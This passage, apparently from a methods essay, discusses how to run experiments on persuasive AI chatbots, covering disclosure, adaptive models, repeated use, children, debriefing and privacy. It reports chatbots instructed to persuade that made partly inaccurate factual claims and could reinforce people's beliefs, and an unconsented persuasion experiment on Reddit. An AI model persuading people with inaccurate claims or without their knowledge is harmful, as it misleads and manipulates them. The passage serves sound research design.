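Wardle and colleagues recommend asking about mental models both before and during the conversation. An early question about whose interests an agent serves could make participants suspicious, which researchers are trying to avoid, so it belongs in the separate survey a few weeks before. Wardle and colleagues also suggest interviews and having people think aloud while they chat. Thinking aloud changes how people pay attention, so a small additional group should do it instead of the participants in the main experiment.

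### Realism, adaptive models and repeated use

Wardle and colleagues also point out that researchers who experiment with an adaptive chatbot don't control the main part of the treatment, which is what the chatbot says. DebunkBot produced 1.4 million words from one paragraph of instructions, and each participant had a different conversation. Wardle and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions and model version, and checking whether results hold with other instructions and models.

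An avatar can also change the conversation itself. To see how much this matters, researchers could randomly assign people to receive fixed messages or have live conversations. If a coach avatar added 2 points of persuasion with fixed messages and 5 points in live conversations, the extra 3 points would depend on the conversation being live, for instance because the model adapted its arguments.

Commercial services are the most realistic option, but Hamada and Gu note that a provider can change the voice or the model without notice, so researchers should record the date and version. Participants' accounts also differ in their settings and in what the AI remembers about each participant. Random assignment balances these differences on average but doesn't remove the noise they add.

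People may respond differently after weeks of use. Salvi and colleagues suggest that repeated shopping could build trust in an assistant or make people more skeptical. The novelty of an interface and the effect of a disclosure may also fade. Researchers could check for such changes by measuring the effect of disclosure in the first, fifth and twentieth sessions.

Asking people repeatedly about persuasion would teach them to look for it. Researchers could instead divide participants at random and ask each person only once, some after the first session and others later. They would also have to count the people who drop out. If a fun interface keeps skeptical users who would have abandoned a dull one, the people remaining in the two interface groups are no longer comparable.

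### Children

An experiment with adults can't show whether an interface is safe for children. The same design could work with children if the measures were simpler. They could choose between two stickers or snacks and then explain in their own words what the character wanted them to do. Neutral groups matter even more with children, because a child may answer yes to a question about advertising just to please the adult who asks it.

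Researchers should check before the experiment that children understand the disclosure. If they don't, its failure to protect them is not evidence about their resistance. Each age group should be large enough to analyze separately, which multiplies the cost. The promoted product should be harmless, and researchers need a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement.

### Debriefing and privacy

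Participants who saw no disclosure don't know about the persuasion until the researchers tell them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explained the experimental groups at the end and repeated that the chatbot had instructions to persuade. Wardle and colleagues doubt that such a debriefing is always enough. Guidelines for debriefing mostly concern fixed material such as a false article, whereas a chatbot can adapt to a person's beliefs and reinforce them over several replies.

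People who learn that a chatbot was trying to persuade them still don't know which of its claims were false. The campaign chatbot made a median of seven checkable factual claims per conversation. In an earlier experiment with the same persuasive instructions, an automated check rated only 62% of GPT-4o's claims as accurate. Researchers can check every claim beforehand if the messages are fixed, and they could send each participant a list of corrections after a live conversation.

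Researchers can also test whether the debriefing worked by measuring attitudes afterwards and again a few weeks later. Wardle and colleagues recommend also following up with people who resisted persuasion, since an irritating conversation may strengthen a false belief or leave someone hostile to chatbots.

More realistic experiments still need participants' consent. Wardle and colleagues condemn an experiment in which researchers used chatbots to persuade people on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without permission. They also warn that transcripts can identify people even without names, because participants reveal details about their health, politics and personal lives. They suggest tiered access, which would let other researchers check conversations that aren't published in full.
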